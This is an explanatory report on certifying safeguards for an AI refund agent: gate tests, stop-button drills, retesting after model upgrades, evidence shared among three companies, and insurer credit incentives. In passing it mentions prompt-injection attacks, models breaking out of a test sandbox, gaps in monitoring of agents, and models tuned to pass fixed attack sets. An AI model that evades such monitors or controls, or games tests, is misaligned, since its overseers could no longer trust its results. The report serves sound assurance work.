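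The stop function needs a drill, preferably an unannounced one. Someone presses the button while the agent is working, and the assessor times how long payments continue and checks what happens to refunds already in the queue. In Srivastava's example, all ten drills succeed, but the 95% lower bound on the success rate is only 69%.

Small samples are a problem for the gate as well. The example sets a limit of 10% on the share of forced payments that get through. None of 25 attempts succeeds, which leaves an upper bound of 13.7%, so the claim stays unresolved. After a repair, none of 60 succeeds and the bound falls to 6%, which is good enough for a restricted pilot. (These bounds are slightly stricter than the 3/n rule gives.)

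In tests of a deterministic gate, the variety of attempts matters more than their number. Sending the same forbidden payment 60 times shows little more than sending it once. An assessor who has read the code can choose one payment for each branch of the rules and learn more from 20 attempts than from 1,000 random ones.

To calculate credit, the assessor can run the same attacks with the control off and then on. Srivastava gives hypothetical results in which harm follows in 12 of 40 tests without the control and 1 of 80 with it. The raw rates suggest a 24-fold reduction in risk, which is the figure a supplier would naturally advertise. A more cautious calculation divides the upper bound on the harm rate with the control by the lower bound on the rate without it, and supports a reduction of only about 2.4-fold.

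The assessor also needs to test human approval under realistic conditions. The assessor can plant bad refund requests among the real ones and count how many the reviewers approve while handling their normal workload. If they approve 30 of 100, the control has a measured failure rate of 30%, whatever the written procedure requires.

### Repeating the tests of the model

An automated control that hasn't changed may not need testing every year. The PCAOB lets auditors rely on an earlier test if they verify that the program is the same and that the company's controls over changes and access still work. After a while they have to test it again, because the control may depend on something else that has changed. For example, a shop may set a cap of 200 per refund with dollars in mind. If it starts selling in Kuwait, the same cap allows refunds of 200 dinars, worth more than $600.

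An attack success rate becomes less reliable over time even if the model stays the same, because attackers keep finding new messages that work on it. The assessor needs new attacks that the developer hasn't seen. Financial auditors similarly have to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them.

A fixed set of attacks is still useful for detecting a change in the model. Many companies use models that run on the developer's computers, and Lab Manager's *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs* warns that a vendor's retraining effectively produces a new model, even if the version number stays the same. If the refund agent's supplier quietly replaced GPT-6 Astra with the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, 1,000 indirect attacks would succeed about 29 times instead of twice at the rates OpenAI published, so a weekly run would reveal the swap.

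When the change is announced, the assessor should run the old and new versions against the same fresh attacks, so that any difference in results comes from the models and not from the attacks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes this kind of comparison among the ways to keep a safety case valid through updates, where a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

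### What each change invalidates

Each test result depends on only some parts of the system. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) proposes listing these dependencies with the evidence and reusing a result only if the list is complete and nothing on it has changed. Replacing the model would then invalidate a code review that the old model helped with, but not a cryptographically verified record of how the software was built.

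At the refund desk, the main changes would have these effects:

| Change | Evidence about the model | Evidence about the gate |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Void | Direct tests stand, but the search for ways round it may not |
| New payment tool | Mostly stands for the old tasks | Void for the new tool, and the search for other routes starts again |
| Wider permission | Mostly stands | Void for the actions it adds |
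| New source of text, such as courier notes | Needs new injection tests | Stands if the gate doesn't use the text |
| Higher refund cap | Stands | Blocking tests need the new limit, and the maximum loss rises |

Srivastava's refund example contradicts the first row. In the example, a major model change invalidates the evidence that the payment system blocks refunds over the limit, even though that check sits outside the model. He labels the dependencies behind this result as illustrative assumptions.

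The disagreement disappears if the assessor treats two results separately. The first is that the gate blocks forbidden payments sent straight to it, which doesn't depend on the model. The second is that a particular model, given the agent's tools and plenty of time, failed to find a way around the gate, and only this result becomes invalid when the model changes.

### When the new model is much more capable

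The second result matters a great deal for an isolated test environment like the one OpenAI's models broke out of, but hardly at all for a payment tool with no destination field.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, has a procedure for checking an unchanged certified product against improved attacks. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) calls this re-assessment. The evaluators update their analysis of the product's weaknesses, repeat the attack tests where necessary, and reuse the other results that still apply.

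This procedure also suits the arrival of a more capable model, except that the stronger attacker may be the upgraded agent the shop itself installs, rather than someone outside the company, as with an ordinary firewall. Keeping the old model doesn't fully solve the problem, because fraudsters can use the new one to write better messages or look for flaws in the payment system. A certifier should therefore repeat the search for ways round the gate when a much more capable model becomes publicly available, whether or not the shop adopts it.

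Under Common Criteria, the certificate holder asks for re-assessment. A company that expects to fail has a reason not to ask, so a scheme for agents would do better to make re-assessment automatic.

The upgrade might also improve the model's behaviour. New tests could then justify giving refusal training more credit than before and the isolation less. But the shop shouldn't infer this from a better overall score. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, warns against installing updates just because they raise average benchmark scores.

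### Triggers and partial reassessment

Besides new models, tools and limits, AIUC's triggers for a new assessment include changes to the agent's memory, its customers and the people or systems that oversee it, as well as near misses and newly discovered abilities. EU law requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification, but a certifier or insurer can ask for one sooner.

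Some changes happen without anyone at the shop deciding on them. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) uses the term "evidence decay" for test results that no longer describe an agent because its memory has filled with old assumptions, a tool has started to work differently or the workload has shifted. An expiry date catches such changes when nobody reports them. When a serious harm is possible, Srivastava suggests testing controls monthly and renewing permission to operate at least every 90 days if the controls are unproven, the evidence is out of date or staff might notice the harm too late. The intervals lengthen to three months and 180 days if the controls are verified, the evidence is current and detection is fast. He offers all these intervals only as illustrations.

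Repeating the full evaluation after each change would be expensive, and companies might delay security fixes to avoid it. Common Criteria therefore starts with an impact analysis. The developer lists each change and the evidence it affects, and the certification authority decides whether the effect is minor or major. After a minor change, the authority adds the new version to the existing certificate. After a major one, independent evaluators test the product again but reuse any earlier results that still apply.

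The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. A redesigned chat window may not affect the evidence at all, but one new line in the gate's allow list could open a route to the bank. Small changes can also add up, and CCDB treats a set of them as major if their combined effect on security is major.

Suppose the shop gives its agent a tool for issuing store credit. The assessor would check the tool's permissions, whether its calls pass through the gate, whether the daily cap counts store credit, and whether the stop button covers the tool. The assessor would also test the model with new attacks that ask for store credit. The assessor could skip retesting the card payment tool if its code and credentials haven't changed, but would still have to check that the agent can't combine the two tools to get around a limit.

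### Evidence held by three companies

In many cases one company trains the model, another builds the agent and a third uses it. Each holds part of the evidence:

| Company | What it can show | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training methods, robustness tests, changes to the model | The shop's tools, permissions and payments |
| Agent builder | The gate's code, the instructions to the model, tests of the whole agent | How the model was trained, and settings the shop has changed |
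| Shop | Live permissions, bank records, staff workload, incidents | The model's training and perhaps the gate's code |

An assessor who talks only to the agent builder could miss that the model is weak or that the shop added an extra credential last week. SOC 2 reports can have a similar gap, because a supplier can either include its subcontractors' controls or leave them out using the "carve-out" method. A builder's report that carves out the model developer provides no evidence about the developer's controls.

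Financial auditors who rely on a supplier's report check its dates, scope and test results. They also check whether the supplier's controls depend on the customer doing something. This last check matters a great deal for agents, because a builder's gate may work only if the shop fills in the list of allowed tools.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tells auditors to obtain independent reports and confirm that they cover the developer's training environment, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. These reports are useful evidence of how the developer works, but an assessor still needs results from attacks on the model. HITRUST, a security certification organisation, requires the model's users to document, test and approve each model change, and to review the release notes when the model comes from outside their organisation.

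Release notes contain only what the developer chooses to disclose, so the builder also needs a contract that guarantees notice of changes and keeps the old version available long enough to test the new one. Small builders have little power to negotiate this. AIUC suggests pooled assurance, in which many customers rely on a shared assessment of the provider. It also warns that if all customers rely on a few assessors, a single mistake can give them all false confidence.

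Independent testing matters even when a company has skilled staff and full access to its own systems. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR in October, reports that outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents.

### How credit rules change incentives

A rule that credits only architecture could weaken demand for safer models. Suppose a robust model costs the shop $20,000 a year more than a weak one, and the insurer charges the same premium for either because the payment tool is the same. The shop then has less reason to pay for the robust model, and developers have less reason to train one. Customers would still bear harms the payment tool can't prevent, such as lies about their refunds.

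Such a rule could also reward controls that exist mainly on paper. Writing "human approval" in a document costs a supplier far less than employing enough reviewers to read each request.

If a certifier uses the same 5,000 attacks every year, a developer can train its model to refuse them all, though the model will improve much less against new ones. Gate suppliers can do the same by writing rules that match the test cases, so certifiers need secret, changing tests for both safeguards.

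These effects are predictions, and agent certification is too new for anyone to have tested them. Buyers also have other reasons to want a good model, since one that follows hidden instructions probably makes other expensive mistakes. Still, a certifier can reduce the risk by setting minimum requirements for both safeguards. It might require that testers find no way around the gate and that the upper bound on the share of injected demands the model obeys stay below 1%. A minimum alone gives nobody a reason to exceed it, so the certifier or insurer would also have to give more credit for better results.

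Credit should also end when a safeguard fails its test. In Srivastava's scheme, a failed retest sends the decision to a higher authority, and the agent stops if the failed control was the only barrier. An insurer could instead raise the deductible for that hazard until the shop repairs the gate and the gate passes a retest. The shop shouldn't keep the credit just because nobody has exploited the flaw yet. Financial auditors likewise judge a weakness by what could reasonably go wrong and how large the error could be, whether or not an error has occurred.

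Withdrawing credit gives companies a reason to avoid tests and hide failures. Expiry dates address the avoidance, because a company that skips a test loses the credit anyway. Hidden failures are harder to deal with. AIUC proposes a common format for reporting incidents and near misses, including which control prevented or limited the loss. These reports would include some of the successes missing from public accounts, such as a gate that blocked a payment after the model had obeyed an attacker.

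Companies will report such cases only if the penalty for reporting isn't too large. If a shop reports a near miss in which the gate worked, an insurer could let it keep its credit for the gate but lower its credit for the model that obeyed. If the shop conceals the near miss and the insurer finds out, the insurer could withdraw both credits.
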